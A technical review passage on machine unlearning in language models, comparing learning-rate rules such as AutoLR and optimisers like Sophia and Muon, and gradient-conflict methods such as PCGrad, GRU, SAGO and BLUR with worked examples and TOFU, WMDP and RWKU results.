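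The curvature estimate is sensitive to small changes in the measured losses because it comes from the difference between nearly equal numbers. If $L_+$ were 0.1011 instead of 0.1012, the slope would fall only to 10.5, but the curvature would halve and $\eta^*$ would nearly double, to 0.00105. At 0.1010, the curvature would be zero and the formula would give no answer. Bu and Xu reduce this problem by using the previous learning rate as $\xi$, so that the measurements cover about the same distance as the steps. They credit the three-point formula to an earlier method, LQA, which works only with plain gradient steps. GeN also works with Adam, because $d$ can be Adam's rescaled direction.

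### What the rule does to NGDiff

For plain steps along NGDiff's direction $u$, the formula simplifies to $\eta^* = \|g_R\|/(2\kappa)$, where $\kappa$ is again the curvature of the retain loss along the update. The whole step is then

$$\eta^* u = \frac{1}{2\kappa}\left(g_R - \frac{\|g_R\|}{\|g_F\|}\,g_F\right).$$

The retain gradient keeps its own length, and the forgetting gradient is scaled to match it, so the steps shrink as the model approaches a good fit to the retain set. NGDiff's steps do not shrink this way when the learning rate is fixed. For plain steps, the rule also removes the only difference between NGDiff and IMTL-G, step length.

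A model that fitted the retain set perfectly would have $g_R = 0$ and would never start to forget. This need not happen in practice, because real batches rarely give a gradient of exactly zero and Adam changes the calculation. In the Phi-1.5 run, AutoLR raised the rate from $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to about $2 \times 10^{-4}$, possibly because forgetting somewhat worsens the model's fit to the retain set, which lengthens $g_R$ and so raises the best rate.

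### Why the forget loss plays no part

In ordinary training, GeN fits the parabola to the loss on all the data. In unlearning, this would select the step that best preserves both sets, including the texts to forget. Maximising $L_F$ instead would call for an infinitely long step, as explained earlier. Fitting the GradDiff objective $L_R - L_F$ can also fail, because its curvature is the difference between two positive numbers, and the parabola has no minimum when the forget loss has the larger curvature.

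Bu and colleagues therefore fit the retain loss alone. Under the second-order estimate, the chosen step lowers $L_R$ and raises $L_F$ if both losses curve upward and the update direction satisfies Lemma 4. However, the rule does not measure how much the model has forgotten, so it cannot determine when to stop, and the experimenter still has to choose the number of epochs.

### When the measurement is misleading

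If the slope is positive but the curvature is negative, the parabola has a maximum instead of a minimum, and $\eta^*$ is negative. Using that value would reverse the step and teach the model the forget set again. Bu and Xu accept a new rate only if the curvature and slope are both positive and the parabola fits the measured losses well ($R^2 > 0.99$). Otherwise they keep the previous rate. The $R^2$ condition has no effect with three measurements, because a parabola can pass through any three points exactly. It can reject a poor fit with five measurements, an option that Bu and Xu also describe.

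Keeping the old rate is reasonable when the curvature is negative, since the retain loss still falls along $d$. A negative slope is more serious because a step along $d$ then raises the retain loss, at least if the step is short, and the program takes it anyway. Lemma 4 rules out a negative slope for plain NGDiff steps but not for Adam, as the earlier two-parameter example showed. Measuring along Adam's direction would reveal a negative slope, and skipping the step would be safer than repeating the old rate.

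The program can also miss a harmful step because it measures the loss on the same batch that supplied the gradient. In the earlier example of a short, noisy retain gradient, the slope was about −0.01 on the full retain set but would be nearly +1 on the batch, so the step would pass every check. A fresh retain batch would give a fairer measurement but would require a third forward pass.

Larger batches also help. Bu and Xu show that sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{B}$ for batches of size $B$, and they recommend large ones. They used batches of 256 texts for GPT-2, whereas Bu and colleagues fine-tuned their models with batches of 16 or 32.

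### The cost of updating every ten steps

Suppose a forward pass on one batch takes one unit of time and a backward pass takes two. Bu and colleagues count three units for an ordinary training step and five for a step with the extra passes. If the program updates the rate only every tenth step, the average is 3.2 units per step.

In another appendix, they start from six units, because unlearning needs a forward and a backward pass on each of the two sets. They then add 0.4 units for AutoLR, an overhead of 6.6 per cent. But AutoLR makes its extra passes only on the retain batch, so the addition should be 0.2 units, or 3.3 per cent. The larger figure would be right if the program also made two extra passes on the forget batch. According to Bu and Xu, a backward pass with LoRA takes only about as long as a forward pass, which makes the overhead about 5 per cent. All of these overheads are small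 compared with trying even one more fixed rate, which takes another full run.

The saving makes the rule slower to respond. With batches of 16 or 32, fifteen epochs on TOFU's 400 forget questions take roughly 190 to 375 steps, so the program updates the rate only about 19 to 38 times. Bu and Xu usually move the rate a tenth of the way to each new estimate, to smooth out errors. After 19 updates, the starting rate would still contribute about 14 per cent of its original value. The published algorithm for unlearning instead adopts each estimate in full, so a single bad estimate can set the rate for the next ten steps.

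A starting rate is therefore still necessary. Bu and Xu trained an image classifier from starting rates that differed by a factor of 1,000 and got similar results. Rates that began too low rose very quickly. A bad start does no lasting harm in ordinary training like theirs, but in unlearning, a few steps at too high a rate could damage the model before the first correction.

### The ablation on Phi-1.5

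Bu and colleagues ran the methods on TOFU with tuned fixed rates and again with AutoLR:

| Method | Verbatim memory, fixed → AutoLR | Utility, fixed → AutoLR | Truth ratio, fixed → AutoLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff, $c = 0.9$ | 0.81 → 0.20 | 0.99 → 0.42 | 0.21 → 0.31 |
| GradDiff, $c = 0.5$ | 0.03 → 0.00 | 0.31 → 0.03 | 0.22 → 0.30 |
| LossNorm | 0.43 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.21 → 0.34 |
| NGDiff | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.61 → 0.75 | 0.29 → 0.35 |

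NGDiff is the only method whose utility rose with AutoLR. LossNorm also benefited, forgetting much more while losing almost no utility. With GradDiff, AutoLR mostly traded utility for forgetting. At $c = 0.9$ the model went from forgetting too little to failing both of the paper's criteria, and at $c = 0.5$ it lost nearly all its remaining utility.

The slope offers a likely explanation. With $c = 0.9$, it becomes negative once

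$$\|g_F\|\cos\phi > 9\,\|g_R\|,$$

and then no positive rate protects the retain loss. NGDiff keeps the slope positive for plain steps, so AutoLR usually has a sensible minimum to find. The results fit this account, although Bu and colleagues don't report how often the slope was negative in their GradDiff runs.

The truth ratio rose for every method in the table, but this is weak evidence that the models improved. It rose from 0.22 to 0.30 for GradDiff with $c = 0.5$, even though that model's utility had fallen to 0.03. A model that can hardly answer a question about the retained authors has not learned to tell true answers from false ones, and may simply give them all similar probabilities.

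The rise in NGDiff's utility is more impressive, but the fixed rates came from a grid of only three values, and a finer grid might have narrowed the gap. AutoLR's final rate of about $2 \times 10^{-4}$ was twice the highest fixed rate, yet the model kept more utility than it did at a constant $10^{-4}$. The gradual increase in the rate may therefore matter more than its average. Bu and colleagues don't report running NGDiff with a fixed schedule that rises in the same way, which could show whether the measurements are necessary.

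### D-Adaptation, Prodigy and DoG

Several other methods also set the learning rate automatically. D-Adaptation, Prodigy and DoG rest on a result for convex losses whose gradients are never longer than some number $G$. If training starts at a distance $D$ from the minimiser and takes $T$ steps, an average of the models along the way has a loss above the minimum by at most

$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta T} + \frac{\eta G^2}{2}.$$

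This bound is smallest at $\eta = D/(G\sqrt{T})$. Nobody knows $D$ in advance, so these methods estimate it in different ways during training.

Bu and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting them. The assumption about $G$ is hard to verify, and two competing objectives have no single minimiser from which to measure $D$. Also, the theory is about minimising a loss, and NGDiff's direction is not the gradient of any loss.

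The objection to the assumptions also applies to GeN. Bu and Xu prove that GeN converges for convex losses with bounded gradients, and they point out that the theory of Prodigy and D-Adaptation uses the same conditions. Neural networks do not satisfy those conditions, but Prodigy often works well on them. When Bu and Xu trained a vision transformer on seven image datasets, Prodigy came within 0.3 percentage points of GeN on the five smaller ones and was 2.6 and 3.7 points behind on the two largest. An ordinary cosine schedule, which lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve, beat GeN on four of the seven.

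The lack of a loss function is a problem for NGDiff's theory, but not for GradDiff or LossNorm, which both minimise a definite objective. NGDiff can still be run with methods that set the learning rate automatically. DoG, for example, sets it to the greatest distance from the starting point so far, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared gradient lengths. A program can compute this with $u$ in place of the gradient.

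The lack of a minimiser is a more practical obstacle. In ordinary training, the model stops moving away from its starting point as it nears a minimum, so DoG's distance estimate levels off. Under ascent, the model may keep moving away. Since NGDiff's direction has a length of about 1.4, a step at distance $r$ would have a length of about $r/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps. If every step pointed the same way, the distance would grow more than a millionfold within a hundred steps. Real steps change direction, so the distance would grow more slowly, but it would still need some limit. Bu and colleagues call these methods incompatible with unlearning and did not test any of them, but they suggest adapting them in future work.

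### Schedules set by hand

Little published work besides AutoLR adjusts the learning rate based on how forgetting is progressing. Most papers use a constant rate or a preset schedule, and some schedules raise the rate while others lower it.

*Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a reverse cosine schedule, in which the rate at epoch $t$ is

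$$\eta_t = \eta_{\min} + \frac{\eta_{\max} - \eta_{\min}}{2}\left(1 - \cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right),$$

with $T = 200$. The rate starts at its minimum and rises slowly at first, much as AutoLR's rate rose on Phi-1.5. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) also sets $T = 200$ but reports at most 50 epochs, by which time the rate has covered only about 15 per cent of the distance to its maximum. The paper then searches for the best number of epochs for each topic. That search matters with a rising rate, because the steps are longest at the end of the run and the model can easily overshoot.

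*FIT to Forget* (2026), which handles up to 300 deletion requests in sequence, uses the more usual schedule of a short warm-up followed by a cosine decay to a tenth of the peak rate. The last steps are small, so the exact stopping point should matter less.

The learning rate may also need to fall from one request to the next when a model receives a series of them. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that at a constant rate, most of the methods it compares forgot too much on the second or third request. It therefore halves the rate after each request, so on TOFU the third request uses a quarter of the initial $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

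None of these schedules responds to what happens during a run. Each of the first two papers also uses its schedule for several of the methods it compares, so the comparisons do not show whether the schedule helps. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) varies the learning rate to study whether further training restores the forgotten knowledge.

### A separate step size for each parameter

AutoLR uses curvature to choose one rate for the whole model. Second-order optimisers use it to choose a separate step size for each parameter. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SOUL*, applied one of these, Sophia, to unlearning. Its update is

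$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{m}{\max(\gamma h, \epsilon)},\, 1\right),$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $h$ is an estimate of the curvature for each parameter. The constant $\gamma$ scales the curvature, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Parameters with high curvature move less, and clipping stops any parameter from moving by more than $\eta$. Jia and colleagues chose Sophia because an older technique, influence unlearning, estimates the effect of removing data with a single step that also divides by curvature. They replaced this single step with many small ones.

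On TOFU's 10 per cent split, Llama-2-7B forgot far more with Sophia than with a first-order optimiser. Under GradDiff, its ROUGE-L score on the forget set was 0.02 with Sophia and 0.52 with the first-order optimiser, while its scores on the retain set were almost the same (0.60 and 0.61). But Jia and colleagues note that the first-order run forgot more slowly, so a higher learning rate or more epochs might have closed part of the gap.

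The privacy result is also worse than it looks. A membership test separated the forget texts from unseen texts with an AUC of 0.79 before unlearning and 0.22 afterwards. Jia and colleagues treat any lower value as better, but an outsider could reverse the test's predictions and get an AUC of 0.78, almost as high as before.

A later comparison by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Unlearning*, suggests that Sophia's advantage is usually small. They ran GradDiff on TOFU with five optimisers and took the harmonic mean of scores for memorisation, privacy and utility:

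| Optimiser | 1B model, 10% | 1B model, 5% | 3B model, 10% | 3B model, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Sophia | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Muon | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| KLShampoo | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SOAP | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Retrained model | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Sophia clearly beat AdamW in only one of the four settings. There, AdamW kept more utility (0.63 against 0.47) but scored lower on removing memorised text (0.25 against 0.57). The AdamW run again seems not to have changed the model enough.

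Muon, KLShampoo and SOAP treat each weight matrix as a unit instead of adjusting its entries separately. Their idealised update factors the gradient of a matrix as $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths of its separate directions, and moves the weights along $UV^\top$, so that every direction has the same strength.

The spectral update can partly balance the two gradients, as NGDiff does. Suppose the forgetting gradient has strength 100 in one direction and the retain gradient has strength 1 in another, with no overlap between them. Clipping their difference would leave the ratio at 100 to 1, but the spectral update makes it 1 to 1. It can't separate the gradients where they share directions. Choi and colleagues do not examine this effect, but it may partly explain why these optimisers mostly scored higher than AdamW.

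Other methods use different step sizes for different objectives or layers. *Forgetting Only What Matters* has separate step sizes for gradient ascent, the retain loss and a term that pushes the model's answers on the forget set away from the original ones, so the experimenter has three rates to tune instead of one. It freezes the layers it does not select, which amounts to a step size of zero. AutoLR could in principle fit a rate for each layer, but it would need two extra forward passes per layer, or 64 for a model with 32 layers, and no published unlearning method seems to do this.

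## The case for giving one objective priority

NGDiff scales the forget and retain gradients to the same length, so neither objective takes priority. Developers may not always want this balance. Someone removing a few facts from a widely used model may be unwilling to lose any general ability, whereas a company legally required to delete data may have to accept some loss. Some researchers therefore apply forgetting updates only where they do not harm retention, while others want to complete the forgetting before they consider retention at all.

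Both groups use forget objectives other than gradient ascent, so let $f$ denote a general forget objective that the method minimises. For gradient ascent, $f = -L_F$ and $\nabla f = -g_F$. The forget and retain objectives conflict when $\nabla f^\top g_R$ is negative.

One small example will do for all the methods. Suppose that a model has two parameters and

$$\nabla f = (3, -6), \qquad g_R = (1, 1).$$

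The gradients $\nabla f = (3, -6)$ and $g_R = (1, 1)$ have inner product $3 - 6 = -3$, so the objectives conflict. GradDiff with equal weights uses their sum, $u = (4, -5)$, whose inner product is $42$ with $\nabla f$ and $-1$ with $g_R$. To first order, a step of $-\eta u$ therefore lowers $f$ by $42\eta$ and raises the retain loss by $\eta$.

### Forgetting only where it does no harm

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* argues that retention should come first because forgetting should cause as few side effects as possible. Its method therefore uses the forgetting gradient only to the extent that it does not conflict with the retain gradient.

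One way to do this comes from PCGrad, a method for multi-task learning. When two gradients conflict, PCGrad removes from each one the component that points against the other. The version for unlearning changes only $\nabla f$:

$$v = \nabla f - \frac{\nabla f^\top g_R}{\|g_R\|^2}\, g_R, \qquad u = v + g_R.$$

In the example, $v = (3,-6) + 1.5\,(1,1) = (4.5, -4.5)$, which is orthogonal to $g_R$, and $u = (5.5, -3.5)$. The inner product of $u$ with $g_R$ is now 2, the same as in ordinary training on the retain set, while the inner product with $\nabla f$ falls only from 42 to 37.5.

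The original two-sided PCGrad would also remove the part of $g_R$ that points against $\nabla f$, which gives $u = (5.7, -3.9)$. Its inner products are 1.8 with $g_R$ and 40.5 with $\nabla f$. In this example, putting retention first improves the retain loss slightly more than two-sided PCGrad does, but produces slightly less forgetting.

The SAGO paper, named here for its own method, which is described below, applies the projection separately to each module of the network, so that a conflict in one module doesn't alter the update in another. This rule is stricter because no module's update may raise the retain loss, even if the other modules' updates would offset the increase. On the biology part of WMDP, projecting module by module left MMLU accuracy at 53.0 per cent, compared with 51.0 for a single projection over all parameters, with almost the same amount of forgetting.

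Wang and colleagues derive the same projection from a constrained problem in their method, gradient rectified unlearning (GRU). They look for the vector closest to $\nabla f$ that does not raise the retain loss to first order:

$$\min_v \|v - \nabla f\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad v^\top g_R \ge 0.$$

With a multiplier $\kappa \ge 0$ for the constraint, the Lagrangian is $\tfrac12\|v-\nabla f\|^2 - \kappa\, v^\top g_R$. Setting its derivative to zero gives $v = \nabla f + \kappa g_R$, and the smallest $\kappa$ that satisfies the constraint is

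$$\kappa = \frac{\max(-\nabla f^\top g_R,\, 0)}{\|g_R\|^2}.$$

If the gradients agree, $\kappa = 0$ and the update does not change. In the example, $\kappa = 1.5$ and GRU steps along $(4.5, -4.5)$. Wang and colleagues trace the idea to Gradient Episodic Memory, a 2017 method that stops a network from getting worse at old tasks while it learns a new one.

Unlike the PCGrad version, GRU does not add $g_R$ after the projection. Wang and colleagues prefer to use the retain gradient only as a constraint because training on it directly may overfit the retain set. The drawback is that GRU cannot lower the retain loss while the gradients conflict. Its update leaves that loss unchanged to first order, but positive curvature still raises it slightly at each step.

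Adding a retain term to $f$ changes the result only when the term is strong enough to remove the conflict by itself, in which case GRU has nothing to correct. In the example, if $f$ is the whole GradDiff objective, its gradient is $(4,-5)$, and the projection gives $(4.5,-4.5)$, the same as before.

GRU also includes two safeguards against error. One is a running average of the retain gradient,

$$\bar g_t = (1-\rho)\,\bar g_{t-1} + \rho\, g_{R,t},$$

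which replaces $g_R$ in the projection to reduce the noise of small batches. A small $\rho$ averages over more batches, but it also includes gradients from earlier versions of the model. On TOFU's 5 per cent split, five epochs with batches of 32 take about 35 steps, and with $\rho = 0.05$ the average reaches back over roughly 20 of them. The other safeguard is to clip the projected gradient.

### A separate decision for every parameter

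A projection treats the gradient, or the part of it in one module, as a single arrow. The SAGO paper proposes a finer rule, sign-align gradient optimisation (SAGO), which compares the two gradients parameter by parameter. With equal weights, the update for parameter $i$ is

$$u_i = \begin{cases} (\nabla f)_i & \text{if } (\nabla f)_i\,(g_R)_i \ge 0,\\ (g_R)_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If the forgetting and retain gradients have different signs for a parameter, changing it to improve predictions of the retain texts would also improve predictions of the forget texts. In the paper's interpretation, such a parameter holds general knowledge, so SAGO updates it using only the retain gradient. If the signs agree, updating the parameter with the forgetting gradient cannot worsen predictions of the retain texts, so SAGO uses that gradient alone.

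In the example, the first parameter has a gradient of 3 in $\nabla f$ and 1 in $g_R$, so SAGO takes 3. The second has −6 and 1, so SAGO takes 1. The resulting update, $(3,1)$, has an inner product of 4 with $g_R$ and 3 with $\nabla f$. SAGO discarded the −6, which was most of the forgetting gradient.

SAGO gives a stronger guarantee than projection, because no parameter moves against its retain gradient. This guarantee largely holds under Adam. Adam's rescaling can make a projected update conflict with the retain gradient again, but it doesn't change the sign of any parameter's update, so it doesn't break SAGO's guarantee. Only Adam's running average of past updates can still move a parameter against its retain gradient.

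However, the rule doesn't guarantee that the model forgets anything. If $\nabla f$ were $(3, -12)$, the update would still be $(3, 1)$. Its inner product with $\nabla f$ would be $9 - 12 = -3$, so the model would relearn some of the forget set. The signs may also be unreliable, since many entries of a gradient are close to zero and can change sign from one batch to the next.

The paper claims that SAGO's update is always closer to the retain gradient than PCGrad's when both use equal weights. This is not true in general, because SAGO drops the retain gradient wherever the two gradients' signs agree. For example, suppose a model has four parameters, with $g_R = (1,1,1,1)$ and $\nabla f = (-1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$. SAGO's update is $(1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$, which has a cosine of 0.64 with $g_R$. PCGrad's update is $(0.175, 1.275, 1.275, 1.275)$, which has a cosine of 0.90.

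### Finishing the forgetting first

Reisizadeh and colleagues start from the reasons for unlearning. If a privacy law requires a company to delete someone's data, or if a model contains instructions for a weapon, then incomplete removal is a failure however capable the model remains. They conclude that forgetting should come first, and that training should use whatever capacity the model has left to preserve its other abilities. They write this as a two-level problem:

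$$\min_{\theta \in \Theta} L_R(\theta), \qquad \Theta = \arg\min_{\theta} f(\theta).$$

The lower level finds all the models that forget as completely as possible, and the upper level picks the one with the lowest retain loss. This makes sense for large networks, which have so many parameters that many different models may forget equally well.

They give a one-parameter example to show that a weighted sum cannot do the same, with $f = |\theta-1| + |\theta+1|$ and a retain loss of $(\theta-2)^2$. Every $\theta$ between −1 and 1 minimises $f$, and the best of these for retention is $\theta = 1$. They write that no weight on $f$ makes the sum equivalent, and that a very large weight leads to an arbitrary point between −1 and 1. But $f$ is constant between those points, so the sum is lowest there where the retain loss is lowest, at $\theta = 1$. Any weight of at least 1 on $f$ gives exactly this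 solution. The example therefore supports the weighted sum, although with a smooth $f$ the sum might only come close to the two-level solution.

Their algorithm, BLUR (bi-level unlearning), does not solve the lower level before it starts on the upper one, which would be slow. Each step combines the two:

$$u = \gamma\,\nabla f + g_R - \frac{\nabla f^\top g_R}{\|\nabla f\|^2}\,\nabla f.$$

The last two terms are the retain gradient without its component along $\nabla f$. BLUR is therefore the mirror image of the PCGrad version above, because it projects the retain gradient and leaves the forgetting gradient whole. With $\gamma = 1$, the example gives

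$$u = (3,-6) + (1,1) + \tfrac{3}{45}\,(3,-6) = (4.2, -5.4).$$

The inner product of BLUR's update direction with $\nabla f$ is 45, which is $\gamma\|\nabla f\|^2$. It equals $\gamma\|\nabla f\|^2$ for any retain gradient, so to first order BLUR lowers $f$ as fast as it would with no retain set. BLUR removes the retain gradient's component along $\nabla f$ even when the two gradients agree and that component would have helped the model forget.

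The inner product with the retain gradient is −1.2, slightly worse than for the plain sum. In general it is

$$g_R^\top u = \|g_R\|^2 \sin^2\psi + \gamma\,\nabla f^\top g_R,$$

where $\psi$ is the angle between $\nabla f$ and $g_R$. In the example this is $1.8 - 3\gamma$, so the retain loss would fall if $\gamma$ were below 0.6. BLUR thus still has a setting that trades forgetting against retention, and the experimenter has to tune it.

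### What each order costs

All these updates except SAGO's have the form $\nabla f + w\,g_R$, up to an overall factor, so each is GradDiff with a retain weight $w$ that the method recomputes at each step.

| Method | Update | Retain weight $w$ | Inner product with $g_R$ | Inner product with $\nabla f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (4, −5) | 1 | −1 | 42 |
| GRU | (4.5, −4.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 40.5 |
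| PCGrad, retention first | (5.5, −3.5) | 2.5 | 2 | 37.5 |
| SAGO | (3, 1) | none | 4 | 3 |
| BLUR, $\gamma = 1$ | (4.2, −5.4) | 0.94 | −1.2 | 45 |

NGDiff would have a weight of 4.7 here, the ratio of the two lengths, so it favours retention more than PCGrad does.

The differences grow as the forgetting gradient gets longer. If it were ten times as long, $(30,-60)$, GRU's weight would rise to 15 and PCGrad's to 16, and their inner products with $g_R$ would stay at 0 and 2, respectively. BLUR's weight would be 0.99, and its inner product with $g_R$ would drop to −28.2, compared with −28 for the plain sum. BLUR therefore offers no protection against a forgetting gradient that dominates the update. It needs an $f$ whose gradient stays moderate, and Reisizadeh and colleagues test it only with such objectives, not with gradient ascent.

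Methods that put retention first forget less when the forget and retain sets are similar. With GRU, $f$ falls only $\sin^2\psi$ times as fast as it would without the constraint. This factor is 0.9 in the example, where $\psi$ is about 108 degrees, but 0.25 at 150 degrees and 0.03 at 170. If a text closely resembles the retain set, GRU may remove almost none of it, which could be unacceptable when the developer has a legal duty to delete it.

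With Adam, the methods' updates may differ less in practice than their formulas suggest. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so in the example the plain sum, GRU, PCGrad and BLUR would all move along $(1,-1)$, and only SAGO would move along $(1,1)$. The match would not be exact in a model with billions of parameters, where some signs would differ, or after the first step, when Adam's updates depend on more than the sign.

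### What the convergence theorems assume

Wang and colleagues prove that GRU converges if $f$ is smooth and bounded below and the learning rate is less than $2/L$, where $L$ limits how sharply $f$ can curve. Each step then lowers $f$ by at least

$$\eta\left(1 - \frac{\eta L}{2}\right)\|v\|^2.$$

Since $f$ is bounded below, the projected gradient $v$ must shrink towards zero. This condition excludes gradient ascent, because $-L_F$ has no lower bound, and it excludes GradDiff for the same reason. Yet GRU improves gradient ascent the most in the paper's experiments.

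The projected gradient can vanish because $\nabla f$ vanishes, or because $\nabla f$ and $g_R$ point in exactly opposite directions. Wang and colleagues call the second case degenerate and suggest drawing a new batch to escape it. But when the gradients over the full data are opposed, no short step can lower $f$ without raising the retain loss, so a method that puts retention first should stop there. A new batch would restart the forgetting only because its gradients differ from the full-data gradients.

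Another theorem gives conditions under which the retain loss after a GRU step is no higher than after the same step without the projection. The curvature of the retain loss along $\nabla f$ must be at least $\sin^2\psi$ times the greatest curvature allowed in any direction. In the example, it must be at least 90 per cent of that maximum, which is demanding for a neural network because its loss usually curves far more in some directions than in others. For short enough steps, the conclusion holds without this condition because the first-order terms dominate. The theorem only compares the two steps, so the retain loss may rise after both.

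Reisizadeh and colleagues need more assumptions for BLUR's theorem, namely that $f$, the retain loss and both gradients are bounded, and that the gradients change at a limited rate. These assumptions again exclude gradient ascent. Strictly, they also exclude the cross-entropy retain loss that BLUR uses, which has no upper limit, unless training stays in a region where that loss is moderate.

Under these assumptions, and with a suitable learning rate, they show that the average of $\|\nabla f\|^2$ over $T$ steps shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$. A small average does not ensure that the final model has a small gradient. They also claim that the limit satisfies $g_R + \zeta\nabla f = 0$ for some multiplier $\zeta$. But if $\nabla f = 0$, then $g_R$ must also be zero, unless $\zeta$ grows without limit. At a typical solution of the two-level problem, the retain gradient $g_R$ is not zero,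 because forgetting takes priority over retention.

It is also unclear whether a developer should want to solve the lower-level problem. Reisizadeh and colleagues mostly use negative preference optimisation (NPO), a bounded forget loss that approaches its minimum as the probability of the forget texts approaches zero. A model retrained without those texts still predicts them moderately well, so fully solving the lower-level problem would make the unlearned model less like the retrained one.

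### Results for retention first

Wang and colleagues tested GRU on TOFU with Llama-2-7B. They report the logarithm of forget quality, which is 0 for the retrained model.

| Method | Log forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Log forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | −32.13 | 0.63 | −48.59 | 0.63 |
| GA | −16.93 | 0.00 | −14.37 | 0.00 |
| GA with GRU | −3.52 | 0.52 | −12.19 | 0.31 |
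| GradDiff | −13.48 | 0.55 | −13.92 | 0.39 |
| GradDiff with GRU | −12.42 | 0.56 | −11.78 | 0.54 |

The scores match possible p-values of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test only if they are natural logarithms. On that reading, the best score in the table, −3.52, corresponds to a p-value of 0.03, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This is still a large recovery for gradient ascent, which had destroyed the model. Forget quality improves much less on the larger split. Some other combinations passed the threshold, including GRU with NPO on Phi-1.5, where the p-value on the 5 per cent split rose to 0.39.

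The improvement did not come from clipping, since gradient ascent with clipping alone had a log forget quality of −20.76 and a utility of 0.00. Within GRU, clipping mainly controls how much the model forgets. When GRU was used with gradient ascent, a clipping threshold of 1 gave a log forget quality of −8.60 and a utility of 0.58. A threshold of 0.001 gave −29.65 and 0.63, so the model had unlearned hardly anything.

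The running average seems to have lowered utility. In runs with gradient ascent and a clipping threshold of 1, utility rose from 0.45 at $\rho = 0.01$ to 0.58 at $\rho = 0.99$, where there is practically no averaging, though forget quality was somewhat better with more averaging. Utility probably suffers because an average over old batches no longer points along the current retain gradient, so the projection removes the wrong component and lets more of the harmful forgetting through.

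With GradDiff and $\rho$ of 0.8 or more, GRU gave exactly the same result as GradDiff alone. Apparently the combined gradient never conflicted with the retain gradient in those runs, so GRU's projection had nothing to remove. But GradDiff still lowered utility from 0.63 to 0.55. First-order conflict on the retain batches therefore can't explain all of the damage. Curvature, the Adam optimizer or knowledge outside the retain set must account for the rest.

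Wang and colleagues also compared models at equal utility, which is more informative than comparing them when both scores change. They mixed the parameters of each unlearned Phi-1.5 with those of the original until the model kept a set share of the original's utility. At 85 per cent on the smaller split, gradient ascent had a log forget quality of −22.0 without GRU and −8.6 with it. At 95 per cent, the scores were −28.1 and −18.8. GRU gave the better trade-off at each level, though all of these models remained far from the retrained one.

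On WMDP the constraint protected much less. Gradient ascent cut Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy from 58.1 per cent to 24.7, and with GRU it fell to 28.5, where guessing would give about 25. For GradDiff, adding GRU raised accuracy after unlearning from 25.9 to 30.0. On MUSE, the knowledge score on the retain set was 69.4 before unlearning, 0 after gradient ascent and 6.7 after gradient ascent with GRU. So a model can satisfy GRU's constraint on every batch and still lose nearly all the ability these benchmarks measure.

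When no retain set is available, Wang and colleagues use a variant called task vector rectified unlearning (TRU). For each part of the forget set, TRU fine-tunes the model further on that part and records how the parameters change. Subtracting this change should make the model forget that part. TRU first removes the component that would harm performance on the rest of the forget set, which stands in for the ordinary language that the model should keep. It then scales each change to length 1 and subtracts the average. On the 10 per cent split with Llama-2-7B, TRU reached a log forget quality of −4.92 and a utility of 0.47, compared with −8.70 and 0.29 for NPO without retain data.

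The SAGO paper reports much better retention on WMDP, also with Zephyr-7B. For the biology questions, lower accuracy means more forgetting:

| Forget and retain losses | Measure | Plain sum | PCGrad | SAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Biology questions | 24.7 | 24.5 | 26.0 |
| GradDiff | MMLU | 25.1 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | Biology questions | 26.1 | 28.7 | 28.2 |
| SimNPO with retain loss | MMLU | 26.7 | 56.4 | 57.4 |

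With SimNPO, a simpler relative of NPO, SAGO kept 96 per cent of the model's original MMLU score of 59.8. Most of the gain came from the projection, and SAGO's rule for individual parameters added only about one point. The PCGrad version also did far better with GradDiff than GRU did on the same benchmark. The two papers used different training settings, but this difference is what one would expect if adding the retain gradient after the projection repairs damage that GRU does not.

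The paper also used RWKU, a benchmark about real people. Llama-3-8B was trained to forget 50 celebrities and then asked about people closely connected with them. The average ROUGE-L score on these questions was 85.1 before unlearning. It fell to 15.5 with GradDiff alone, 18.8 with PCGrad added and 32.1 with SAGO added. With SimNPO, the score was 44.9 alone, 53.5 with PCGrad and 56.9 with SAGO, but both PCGrad and SAGO also left slightly more knowledge of the 50 celebrities. SAGO's advantage is larger here than on WMDP, but even its best score was a third lower than the score before unlearning. The retain set contained articles about 50 other celebrities, so the retain gradient probably contained little information about the people connected with the forgotten ones.

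### Results for forgetting first

Reisizadeh and colleagues ran BLUR with the NPO loss on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. Forget quality rose from 0.40 with plain NPO to 0.80 on the 5 per cent split, and from 0.08 to 0.91 on the 10 per cent split. Utility rose from 0.47 to 0.52 and from 0.51 to 0.55 respectively, but remained below the original 0.60. BLUR came very close to the retrained model, which suggests that training stopped well before $f$ reached its minimum.

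On WMDP they also combined BLUR with RMU, the method based on internal activations that Li and colleagues published with the benchmark:

| Method | Biology questions | Cybersecurity questions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
| NPO | 42.5 | 28.3 | 40.0 |
| BLUR with NPO | 27.6 | 26.5 | 48.4 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| BLUR with RMU | 26.9 | 26.6 | 57.0 |

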